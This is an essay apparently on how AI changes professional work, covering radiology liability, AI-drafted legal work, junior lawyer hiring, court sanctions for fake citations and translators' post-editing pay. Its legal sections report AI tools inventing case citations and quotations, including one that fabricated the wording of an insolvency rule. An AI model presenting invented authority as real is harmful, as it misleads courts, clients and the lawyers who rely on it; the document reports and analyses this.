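American rules make it hard to remove the radiologist even where software could read a scan alone. When a hospital uses assistive or triage software, a licensed physician has to read the scan and sign the chart. Developers of these tools only have to show the FDA that their software matches products already on the market. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard, and its developers must prove that it will refuse blurry scans or images from unfamiliar machines. According to Works in Progress, a retrained model also needs new approval.

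Payment rules have a similar effect. Medicare requires a physician's final reading, and the law firm Reed Smith notes that health insurers often pay only for assistive tools. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of US malpractice payouts, and malpractice insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Some policies now cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and the insurer Berkley sells an "Absolute AI Exclusion". A hospital that let software sign reports could lose both payment for the readings and its malpractice cover.

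These rules make the signature a bottleneck task, so a hospital can't respond to a radiologist's pay demand by switching to software. That supports radiologists' pay, but it also puts them in the moral crumple zone. Bettelheim reports that Johns Hopkins University researchers found people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

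The rules require a radiologist's signature, but they don't protect the radiologist's reading time or fee. Suppose a radiologist reads 15 scans an hour at $10 each, and one scan in 100,000 leads to a claim. At 1,500 hours a year, the radiologist would face a claim about every four and a half years. If software doubles the radiologist's speed and payers halve the fee, hourly pay stays at $150, but claims come twice as often.

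### Moving liability to hospitals or developers

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Responsibility would fall on developers and vendors, and on hospitals or insurers that require doctors to use a particular product. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

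The best argument for this is that doctors often can't check what the software did. A system may rely on incomplete laboratory results or rank an urgent case as routine without the doctor knowing. Developers can correct such a fault for every hospital at once. However, the AMA represents the doctors who would benefit, and broad protection from liability would give them less reason to check the software's work. In the economic model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026), sufficiently high liability for doctors also pushes the developer to make its software equally accurate for all patients, because doctors become reluctant to use software that works less well for some.

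The AMA's proposal also does little for the radiologist in Bernstein's experiment. There the software was right, and the patient was injured because the radiologist overruled it. Evidence about false alarms would help that radiologist, as would a promise from the hospital to cover anyone who overrules the software for documented reasons.

Hospitals are natural candidates for more of the liability because they choose the software, decide when radiologists see its results and set the workload. A hospital that had to pay for misses would have a reason to allow time for a second look. It might instead order radiologists to follow up every flag, which would add to the extra testing. Small hospitals also can't easily test software they didn't build. Hospitals generally want developers to be responsible for monitoring the software's performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes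 monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

Developers could spread the cost of errors across all their customers. Suppose one scan in 100,000 leads to damages of $500,000. A developer that paid all the damages would have to charge another $5 a scan. At the earlier prices of $2 for the software and $10 for a reading, software that replaced the reading would cost $7, which is still cheaper. If a radiologist still read every scan, the total would rise from $12 to $17, minus any savings on the radiologist's insurance. Full developer liability is therefore easier to afford when the software works alone. Prunoiu, Juverdeanu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence* that heavier liability could discourage developers and hospitals from adopting useful tools.

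One proposal is to base liability on how independently the software works. The doctor would bear the risk when software only supports a decision, and the developer would probably be liable for software faults when the system acts alone. This matches liability to control, but triage can fall between these two cases. In the Swedish trial, a radiologist read every scan, so the software seems only to have supported decisions. But its score also determined which women got a second reader, and the radiologist who read a scan alone had no say in that.

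## AI-drafted legal work: time saved, checking, and the hiring of junior lawyers

Legal software gives the lawyer a whole draft to check, whereas triage software gives a radiologist a score or a marked spot. The table breaks down the work on a motion, a written request for a judge to decide something.

| Step | What AI can do | What a person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Summarise the client's documents, build a timeline | Ask for missing facts, find out what the client wants |
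| Research | Find and summarise cases | Decide whether the search missed anything important |
| Drafting | Write the whole first draft | Choose the arguments, rewrite the weak parts |
| Citation checking | Flag cases that don't exist and quotes that don't match | Read the cases that matter |
| Judgement | Suggest counterarguments | Decide what to argue and whether to file |
| Signature | Nothing | Sign and answer for the result |

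Contract review has similar steps, but the lawyer compares each clause with the client's usual terms instead of looking up cases. Software also drafts contracts quickly, taking seconds per task in a benchmark described in LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025), compared with nearly 13 minutes for people.

### How long the checking takes

A false citation looks just like a real one. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. About a quarter of the early models' citations didn't match a real case. The rate fell to 1.23% with a model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less well known,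 so they take longer to verify. These rates leave out citations to real cases that don't support the argument, which are harder to spot.

If a draft cites thirty cases, about two are false at GPT-5.1's rate, but the lawyer has to look up all thirty to find them. At two minutes each, that takes an hour. Reading a case closely enough to see whether it supports the argument might take ten minutes, so reading all thirty would add five hours. A lawyer who looks up every case and reads only the twelve most important would spend three hours.

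Software can do part of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them by searching legal databases. It caught 84% of the errors overall and 95% of the altered quotations, but only 53% of the wrong page references. Judging by its scores, more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Newer models may well do better, but someone still has to look into each warning.

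Lawyers could save time by checking only where a tool tends to fail, but *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that they rarely have measurements showing where that is. A tool that copies quotations faithfully may still overstate what a case decided, and developers keep changing their models. Of the 72 lawyers surveyed for the contract benchmark, all of whom used AI, 35% said easier verification would do most to increase their use of it, and 21% said better accuracy would.

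Review time also depends on how the software presents its evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Los Angeles court on debt cases that the court usually decides without hearing from the defendant. Their tool checks each file against the legal requirements and highlights the passages behind its conclusions. In a randomised trial, 66 law students reviewed files with or without it. Those with the tool were 25.9% faster per requirement on average and 6.0% more accurate.

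Even when software pointed to the exact line, the students needed about three-quarters of the time. But people working alone also make mistakes. The researchers audited 188 cases the court had decided for the debt collector and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment. The court's staff have about four minutes for each file, which averages 55 pages.

### What the trials found

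*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which law students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), first released in March 2025, reports a larger trial of two newer kinds of tool. Each of 127 law students did six assignments, including a client email, a legal memo and a non-disclosure agreement. They did two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview and two with Vincent AI. o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI is a legal product that retrieves real sources and drafts from them. The table gives the results as reported in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025). A hallucination is false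 material that the model presents as real, such as an invented case.

| | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved (five of six tasks) | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Quality gain (four of six tasks) | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Hallucinations in all the students' work | 3 | 11 |

Students completed roughly 250 assignments with each tool, averaging about one hallucination per 85 assignments with Vincent and one per 23 with o1-preview. Students without AI made about as many such errors as those with Vincent. The tools improved litigation work but not the non-disclosure agreement, and only o1-preview deepened the legal analysis. Two law firms and the two universities funded the trial, and the makers of both tools gave the students free access.

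The published article also reports productivity gains of 50% to 130%. These combine speed with quality, so they don't measure hours saved. Even the largest time saving in the table, 37%, would only cut a ten-hour task to 6.3 hours.

A 2026 trial with a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, tested how law students performed after the AI was taken away. According to Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, about 100 students first summarised the law from a packet of sources, and those who used AI did 50% to 70% better and finished sooner. Everyone then applied the law to a client's problem without AI. The students who had used it earlier still did better, probably because they started from a sounder summary.

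In the last task, all the students used AI to revise their memos. Weak memos often improved, but strong ones sometimes got worse. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, adds that students had only 20 minutes to revise, and that the researchers advise against using AI when tired or short of time. Choi and colleagues also found that the weakest students benefited most. If the same is true in law firms, the gap between average and excellent juniors will shrink, and so might the extra pay the excellent ones can demand.

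People given access to a tool may not use it. In *Training for Technology*, Chen and Bao (2026) gave some of the 164 law students in their study the option of using AI on an exam. Ten minutes of training raised the share who used it from 26% to 41%.

These trials used students and ready-made packets of facts. Newer AI models have since surpassed the ones tested, so the trials probably understate how well AI can now draft. They are a better guide to how people handle AI drafts, because that changes more slowly.

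Some firms report far bigger savings. Best Law Firms' *Law Firm AI ROI* repeats an example from Harvard's Center on the Legal Profession in which AI cut the time an associate took to respond to a complaint from 16 hours to three or four minutes. If those minutes cover only the drafting, which would then be at least 240 times faster, and a lawyer spends two hours checking the response, the whole job is about eight times faster.

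Lawyers' own estimates of the time saved are more modest. In the survey behind LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), 38% of those who use generative AI said it saves them one to five hours a week, and 14% said six to ten. These answers can be consistent with the trials. If a lawyer spends a quarter of a 40-hour week on tasks that AI shortens by 30%, the saving is three hours.

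### Who bills the hours

Suppose a junior lawyer spends ten hours drafting a motion and a senior lawyer spends one hour checking it. With AI, drafting falls to two hours and checking rises to three. The total falls from eleven hours to five, a saving of 55%. That is larger than any saving in the trial of Vincent and o1-preview, but much smaller than the 80% cut in drafting time.

The effect on the firm depends on who does the checking. The senior might do all three hours, or the junior might spend two hours looking up cases and leave one hour for the senior. The table uses assumed billing rates of $400 an hour for the junior and $800 for the senior. The junior costs the firm $150 an hour ($225,000 a year over 1,500 hours), and the senior costs $300 an hour.

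| | Before AI | AI, senior checks | AI, junior checks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior hours | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Senior hours | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Bill at hourly rates | $4,800 | $3,200 | $2,400 |
| Cost of the lawyers' time | $1,800 | $1,200 | $900 |
| Left for the firm, hourly billing | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| Left for the firm, fixed fee of $4,800 | $3,000 | $3,600 | $3,900 |

When a firm bills by the hour, the client gets the saving and the firm earns less on each motion, so it loses money by adopting AI unless it gets more work or raises its rates. At its old rates, it would need 50% more motions to earn what it did before if seniors do the checking, and twice as many if juniors check first. Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving, at least until a rival offers to do the motion for less.

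Juniors lose hours whether seniors do the checking or juniors check first. The firm needs five times as many motions to give juniors the hours they had before if seniors check, and two and a half times as many if juniors check first.

Staffing changes even more than these figures suggest, because senior time is limited. Before AI drafting, a senior with 1,500 hours a year could check 1,500 motions, which kept ten juniors busy. At three hours per motion, the same senior can check only 500, and drafting them takes less than one junior's working year. If juniors check first, the senior can again handle 1,500 motions, with four juniors. Whether a firm trusts juniors to check may therefore affect their jobs more than how well the software drafts.

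So far, many clients haven't seen the savings that AI should bring them under hourly billing. ComplexDiscovery's *We Wanted Smarter Legal Tech but Instead Got an Expensive Dependency* describes a survey of 657 in-house legal staff in 30 countries. Nearly 60% had noticed no savings from their outside lawyers' use of AI, and 58% said firms hadn't changed their prices to reflect it.

Firms may have saved little time, or they may have spent the time saved on more work. Thomson Reuters' *AI Makes Lawyers Work More, Not Less* discusses a Berkeley study suggesting that the promised free hours don't materialise. Litigation adds a further reason to do more, because each side wants to outdo the other. If one side can afford three more motions, the other has to answer them, a point raised in a Lawfare podcast on a report co-written by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. This kind of demand could preserve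 many junior hours, though clients would pay for them.

### Fewer young hires in exposed jobs

The broadest evidence on junior workers comes from payroll records covering millions of Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with June 2026. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. The gap was 15% a year earlier, when the researchers first published their findings.

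Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employers mostly cut hiring rather than dismissing more people, and base pay barely changed. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Where people mainly use it to support their own work, employment was flat or rising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused this. Exposed and unexposed occupations were already diverging during the pandemic, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample. Comparing occupations with a similar share of college graduates also cuts the estimated loss in the most exposed fifth of occupations from about 18 percentage points to 9, which is barely distinguishable from chance. This comparison matters for law because nearly everyone in the field has a degree. Rising interest rates are a popular rival explanation,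 but they fit the timing less well. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that rates don't explain why young workers in exposed jobs fared so much worse than others, and the gap has kept growing long after rates peaked.

In a 2025 paper, Harvard researchers Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger used résumés and job postings to identify firms that had begun to adopt generative AI, and compared them with firms that hadn't. Junior employment fell at the adopters from 2023, again mostly through slower hiring, while senior employment kept growing. This comparison gives better evidence on whether AI caused the decline, but firms choose whether to adopt, and the adopters may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

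Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including legal professionals, and linked their answers to official pay records. They reported in 2025 that using chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and they ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving only about 3% of their time.

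The Danish and American results can both be right. The Danish estimate is an average across workers of all ages, using data up to 2024, and in the American payroll data total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still grew by about 4%. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of that sample, so a fall in their employment can have little effect on an average. Danish employers may also have been slower to change their hiring.

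### What the legal job market shows

Law seems to contradict the American findings. It is one of the occupations that people expect AI to change most, yet new law graduates are finding work at close to record rates. The National Association for Law Placement reported in a press release that 92.8% of 2025 graduates had jobs about ten months after graduating. Only the class of 2024 had done better, at 93.4%. A record 84.6% of the 2025 class had full-time, long-term jobs that require a law licence, as Yona reported for FindLaw.

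However, NALP's *Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026) reports over 940 fewer entry-level positions in private practice than a year before, a drop of between 4% and 5%. It notes that declines this large are rare, and that similar ones came in 2010, after the financial crisis, and in 2015, when firms adjusted to new technology and cheaper competitors.

A smaller graduating class explains much of this. The 2025 graduates reported 2,700 fewer jobs than the class before, and Leipold attributes the fall to class size in *The Job Market for New Law Grads Has Always Been About Supply*. When over nine in ten graduates find work, a smaller class will almost certainly fill fewer jobs, so neither the employment rate nor the job count can show whether firms wanted fewer juniors. A count of unfilled vacancies would be a better test.

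The pay figures show no sign of collapse. In NALP's *Class of 2025 National Summary Report* (2026), the median starting salary for graduates in private-practice jobs that need a law licence was $156,875. A quarter of these graduates earned $97,500 or less, and a quarter earned $225,000 or more. The median covers both small local firms and large corporate ones, so it could fall because large firms hired fewer graduates, even if no firm cut its pay.

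Law doesn't settle the question for two more reasons. Large firms choose many of their graduates about two years ahead, so they made many of their offers to the class of 2025 in 2023, before they had much experience with AI. Even people who go straight through college and law school graduate at about 25, so the age group that lost the most jobs in the payroll data contains few lawyers. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is only about 5 percentage points, small enough to be chance.

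Legal jobs that people can enter in their early twenties, such as paralegal work, may be a better comparison. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected little or no growth in paralegal jobs between 2024 and 2034, compared with about 4% for lawyers. This forecast doesn't measure the effect of AI, but it fits the idea that licensing protects lawyers, since a paralegal may do the same research as a junior lawyer but can't sign the motion.

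Contract reviewers, the lawyers agencies hire by the hour to sort documents for large cases, are probably more exposed than either. Their job is a weak bundle, much like that of the remote radiologist paid per scan. Official statistics don't count them separately, so they could lose a lot of work without any visible change in the figures for lawyers.

Corporate legal fees have been rising steadily, according to an essay in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. This helps lawyers' pay in the short run, but clients haven't had the price cut that would lead them to order more work.

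*Market Resiliency Amid Systemic Churn* reports that departures among early-career associates at law firms rose markedly in 2025, while graduate hiring stayed stable. The rise doesn't show that AI was pushing associates out, because they also leave when other employers compete for them.

### Learning the job without the drafts

Junior lawyers traditionally learned judgement by writing drafts and seeing what a senior changed. A junior who reads forty cases to find the three that matter also learns to recognise irrelevant ones. Clients paid for much of this practice because firms billed them for the hours.

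Senior lawyers already see gaps in juniors' skills. *Research suggests AI is impacting junior lawyers' judgement* (Legal Cheek, 2026) reports a LexisNexis survey of nearly 900 UK lawyers, in which 72% named deep legal reasoning as the biggest skills gap among juniors. Weak checking of sources was a concern for 69%, and only 2% thought AI strengthened learning. The survey collected opinions and did not test the juniors, and seniors may always have complained about beginners. LexisNexis also sells AI tools, which it says make verification easier.

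The Minnesota trial had a more hopeful result, since students who began with AI later reasoned better without it. But the exercise took less than three hours. It can show that a good summary helps with the next task, but not what happens to someone who uses an AI summary for every task over five years. The researchers warn that new lawyers may fail to develop skills if they don't learn to work through hard questions themselves. Evidence from medicine, such as the Polish colonoscopy study, is similarly incomplete.

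Weak checking skills are a particular problem because checking is much of the work that remains. According to a study summarised in Sports Law Expert's *Study Warns AI Is Disrupting Traditional Training Model for Junior Lawyers* (2026), firms increasingly expect juniors to evaluate and challenge AI output instead of writing the first draft. Juniors who have never written a good argument may find it hard to notice what an AI-drafted argument is missing.

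In the staffing example, AI triples the senior time each motion needs if seniors do the checking. It also cuts the junior posts from which future seniors come. A firm that hires one junior instead of ten saves money now but may have nobody to promote in eight years. It could hire experienced lawyers from rivals, but not if the rivals have also stopped training juniors.

Practice need not be very expensive. At the costs in the table, a junior who drafts one motion a month by hand spends eight extra hours on it, which costs the firm $1,200 a month, or $14,400 a year. That is about 6% of a $225,000 salary. It is less clear that the firm will get its money back, because juniors who leave take the skill with them, and the rise in early departures makes the investment less attractive.

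Some firms are trying to build junior lawyers' training into their AI tools. In LexisNexis' *The mentorship gap*, the UK firm Shoosmiths says it is designing its tools to help people learn as well as save time. The firm hasn't yet shown whether juniors learn more that way.

So far, firms have mostly changed their tools, not their staffing or prices. In the survey that found lawyers saving a few hours a week, 46% of firms had introduced general-purpose AI, and 34% had AI built for legal work. Law360's *AI Set To Transform Junior Lawyer Roles, Survey Finds* (2026) reports that most law firms in another survey planned to use AI in 2026 to support people, not replace them. In that survey, 74% of the law firms said partners were the least prepared to use AI, and 54% said associates and analysts were the best prepared. The lawyers with the most legal judgement are therefore often the least familiar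 with how the tools go wrong. This is a practical reason for a junior and a partner to check drafts together, which would also restore some of the teaching that juniors used to get from having their work marked up.

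## AI-drafted legal work: who is responsible for errors

The law firm Pinsent Masons had applied to a London court to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to someone else and release him from liability for them. In March 2026 the judge asked what power he had to grant that release for company liquidations. Ten days later the firm replied with a quotation from the insolvency rules that would have given the judge that power, but an AI tool the firm was piloting had invented the quotation.

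In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), the High Court reconstructed what happened, partly from 59 pages of chat with the tool. A recently qualified associate had asked the tool what the rule said. Its answer included the invented text and a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The associate emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI, and later had the tool draft the letter to the court.

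The partner in charge assumed the quotation was accurate and approved the letter. The senior associate only skimmed it because the partner had already checked it. The junior then asked the tool where the quotation came from. It advised looking up the rule, or else removing the quotation marks and rewording the text as a paraphrase. Nine minutes after the tool's last message, the junior sent the letter without the quotation marks but with the text still presented as the rule. The letter didn't name its author and gave the senior associate as the contact.

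The judge looked up the rule and asked for an explanation. The senior associate assumed the junior had been summarising several rules and told the junior to say so. The junior pasted that instruction into the tool, which produced a rationale that nobody had followed. The judge found the second letter misleading too.

In May the judge publicly admonished the firm, the partner and the senior associate. He didn't name the junior, who had given no evidence, but called the junior's conduct "very troubling". He considered contempt proceedings against the junior, then left the matter to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), to which the firm had already reported itself. The firm paid its clients' extra costs. The judge said that a truthful explanation and an apology after the first letter might have ended the matter.

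Elish's concept of the moral crumple zone does not fit this case well, because any of the three lawyers could have prevented the error by opening a free website. The two layers of supervision failed because each person relied on someone else to check.

### Why the lawyer answers for the machine

American lawyers' responsibility for AI output comes from duties that predate the technology. The duty of competence requires them to understand the tools they use. Candour to the court forbids false statements of law and requires lawyers to correct any they have made. The duty of supervision makes them responsible for the work of juniors and assistants. In federal court, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry into the law.

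In 2024 the American Bar Association applied lawyers' ethical duties to their use of generative AI in its Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, since the states set and enforce their own rules. It requires managers to adopt clear policies on AI but sets no fixed amount of checking, because the amount needed depends on the tool and the task, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

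England's High Court set out similar duties in June 2025 in a case called Ayinde. Lawyers who use AI for research, or rely on someone else's AI research, must check it against authoritative sources, just as they must check a trainee's work. The court also told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures against misuse. It can respond to false material with measures ranging from public criticism to a referral to the police. One barrister argued that her false citations stood for sound legal principles, but the court said this missed the point.

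Despite the warning, the immigration chamber of the Upper Tribunal saw a considerable increase in citations of fictitious cases in the second half of 2025, according to its decision in *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). In one of the two matters it considered, an adviser insisted that he hadn't used AI, then concluded that he had probably clicked on Google's AI mode by accident. In the other, a solicitor said that a part-time trainee, who turned out to be his brother, had written the filing. The tribunal referred the solicitor to the Solicitors Regulation Authority.

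The tribunal added that a supervisor who lets a junior's false citations through is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work, because the supervisor has also failed to help the junior develop. Its judicial review form now requires a lawyer to confirm that every cited case exists, can be found under the citation given and supports the argument. A lawyer who gives this confirmation when a citation is false should expect to be referred to their regulator.

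American rules are moving the same way. California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI, and Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to state that its citations and quotations are not fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

### How many cases courts have found

The best-known count is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin. It covers court decisions worldwide that deal with invented citations and other false AI material. Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill broke down the 1,492 American entries as of 12 October.

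| US entries in the database | |
|---|---|
| Involving people without a lawyer | 885 |
| Involving lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyer entries with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |
| Lawyer entries with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Median payment in lawyer entries | $3,000 |
| Largest payment in lawyer entries | $110,204 |

The payments include opponents' legal fees as well as fines. More than half of the lawyer entries list neither a payment nor a professional sanction, and some record only a warning.

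People without lawyers are the largest group. Liu and colleagues note that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can invent cases. No regulator can discipline them, but they can lose their case. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed one such person's complaint and ordered them to pay the other side's fees and costs.

The database counts only false material that a court noticed and discussed, so it doesn't measure how often lawyers file such material. The Pinsent Masons application was uncontested, so no opponent could spot the error. The judge caught it because he knew that part of the rules well and was surprised by a power he had never seen. The database's coverage also varies by country and is strongest for the US because its court records are easier to get. A separate British tracker of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 in October (Lee, 2026,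 *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. He had found only 117 in the fourth by late November, though that figure will rise. He attributes the decline largely to better AI tools and thinks there aren't that many cases overall. Part of the decline may also be due to errors that are harder to catch, such as a false account of a real case.

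Specialist software doesn't remove the risk. The database lists the tool used in 117 of the entries about lawyers, and in 30 to 40 of those it was a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article that found false material in 17% to 33% of answers from leading legal research tools.

### When courts punish the firm

In Mata v. Avianca, the 2023 New York case that made AI errors in legal filings famous, the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. One lawyer had used ChatGPT and the other had signed the filing. In June 2026 a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months, and put their firm under a certification requirement for two years. In England, a judge referred two solicitors and their firm to the Solicitors Regulation Authority over apparently AI-generated authorities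 in an appeal, according to Solicitor News' *Judge refers solicitors to SRA over AI-generated fake case citations*.

A firm can sometimes protect itself with a policy and training. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a court that imposed no sanction on a firm with a written AI policy and over 200 trained staff. The lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay $2,500 himself. After learning that his quotations didn't exist, he had removed the quotation marks and left the inaccurate description of the cases, much as the Pinsent Masons junior did. Pinsent Masons also had a policy, which made staff "responsible and accountable" for work they produced with AI, but the judge still admonished the firm.

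Lawyers can also blame juniors for errors. In 2023 a Colorado lawyer who had cited fake cases falsely blamed a legal intern. The state suspended him for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation. Courts often treat such excuses more harshly than the original mistake. In several of the cases Vaquill reviewed, judges said they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty, or might have, if the lawyer had been honest from the start.

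### What this does to the remaining work

Under Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer who bills by the hour can charge for the time spent checking a draft, but not for the hours that AI saved. The opinion also warns that charging the same fixed fee when AI makes the work much quicker may be unreasonable. This limits how much of the savings from AI an American firm can keep under fixed fees.

Fines give firms only a weak financial reason to check. Looking up 30 citations takes a junior about an hour, which costs the firm $150 in the earlier staffing example. If the only penalty were a $3,000 fine, checking would save money only if the chance of a fine were above 5%. A regulator's investigation or a judgment that names the firm can cost far more, but a tired associate with a deadline may not think about either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites research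 which found that service workers who didn't check AI output skipped it mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

Holding supervisors more responsible for errors should encourage better checking, but it could also reduce the number of juniors a firm employs. In the earlier example, a senior lawyer could keep four juniors busy if the juniors looked up the citations first. If the senior now repeats the look-up, each motion takes two senior hours instead of one, so the senior can keep only two juniors busy. Juniors could avoid much of that repetition by attaching the relevant page of every cited case, which would let the senior compare the quotations in minutes.

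Juniors usually don't choose the firm's software, decide how much training they get or set their own deadlines. When the SRA investigates the Pinsent Masons junior, it can consider what training the firm provided. That matters because a firm can easily tell staff to check everything, but staff need time to do it. Courts also can't normally discipline the company that made the software. In medicine, by contrast, doctors are lobbying to move liability to developers.

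### Law firms built around software

In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield, a firm that uses AI to help clients recover debts of up to £10,000. Its co-founder Philip Young told Legal Futures that the process took eight months (*SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*). A client uploads invoices and contracts, and the software drafts the letters and court documents. The software combines fixed rules with a language model, and the rules have overall control. In *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026), Young says that the client approves every document and that a lawyer checks those the language model helped to write.

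Garfield uses software to prepare legal claims, but the SRA requires named solicitors to remain accountable, as Law360 reported in *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm*. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as the head of legal practice. By mid-2026 clients had started more than 600 claims and Garfield had recovered or resolved over £500,000, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). One of those claims, for over £7,000 in unpaid fees, was Garfield's first reported court victory. The software prepared the case, including four witness statements, but a human barrister argued it at trial.

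Young, who sells Garfield, told Thomas that lawyers rarely need to change its documents, so having a person check them may soon be more of a risk than a benefit. But a low rate of corrections could mean either that the documents are good or that the reviewers have stopped looking closely. An independent audit of a sample could show which.

In February 2026 the SRA authorised LawFairy, which applies coded immigration rules to visa applications. The firm says its system flags questions of judgement for people to handle. By November it had completed its first consumer case, a visa for a Swiss national (Rose, 2026, *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*). Sönke Lund, who chairs a working group on AI at the International Bar Association, asks whether complaints systems are ready for disputes in which no individual lawyer exercised judgement. If the coded rules miss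 an exception, the client can complain about the firm, but there may be no lawyer's decision to examine.

Other new firms keep more of the traditional structure. Conclusive Legal launched on 24 November 2026 and offers fixed-price litigation that it describes as AI-powered but "human first", according to Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026).

Thomas reported that, as of April 2026, no other country had followed the SRA in authorising firms of this kind, although Utah and Arizona were allowing new types of legal business, including some built around technology. Arizona has let people who aren't lawyers own law firms since 2021, but each such firm must have a lawyer responsible for compliance. Both states also license non-lawyers to handle certain family, housing and debt cases on their own. These providers answer to a regulator for their work, so a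 client can hire someone accountable without paying for a lawyer. If more states allowed this and the providers used AI to draft, lawyers would face cheaper competition for signing documents and answering for them, the one step that software can't do.

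## Machine translation and the translators who correct it

Translators check machine drafts much as lawyers do, but most clients don't need a licensed translator's signature. Translators therefore have less bargaining power than lawyers, and agencies have already repriced their work.

### How post-editing works

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. Most freelancers who do it work through agencies, which find the clients. The agency runs the text through translation software and sends the freelancer the original and the draft side by side. The freelancer compares each sentence of the draft with the original, accepts, repairs or replaces it, and checks that names and technical terms are consistent throughout.

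Agencies usually pay by the word for post-editing, the correction of machine translation, and pay less than for translation. Girletti and Lefer surveyed freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland for *Lost in compensation* (2025). Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation and €0.06 for post-editing, which is 40% less. The first average comes from 90 people and the second from 40, so the averages don't show that any one translator took a 40% cut.

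Some translators report deeper cuts in their rates. The journalist Sarah O'Connor interviewed translators for a book and described their work in the Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation*. One, who translates legal, financial and academic texts, said agencies had halved their rates per word. Petr Čermoch, who subtitles television shows in Czech, said a big agency had cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, a 70% cut.

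### When the translator earns more

Whether post-editing pays better or worse per hour depends on the discount and on how much time the draft saves:

new hourly income = old hourly income × (1 − discount) ÷ (1 − share of time saved)

Correcting machine translation raises a translator's hourly earnings if it cuts the time per word by a larger percentage than the pay per word. Suppose a translator produces 400 words an hour from scratch and earns €0.10 a word, or €40 an hour.

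| Discount | 20% of time saved | 40% of time saved | 60% of time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | €30 | €40 | €60 |
| 50% | €25 | €33 | €50 |
| 70% | €15 | €20 | €30 |

At a 70% discount, the translator has to work more than three times as fast to earn the same. Mark Rawson, who translates between Chinese and English, told O'Connor that checking a draft thoroughly is two or three times harder than translating. If he is right about his language pair, correcting a machine's draft may save him almost no time, in which case a 50% discount would roughly halve his hourly income. Other translators may save a lot of time on repetitive texts in languages that the software handles well.

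A translator who earns more per hour may still earn less per week. Before the change, 10,000 words a week take 25 hours and bring in €1,000. With a 40% discount and 60% of the time saved, the same words take ten hours and bring in €600. The translator then needs two-thirds more words to earn €1,000 again, and may not find that much work.

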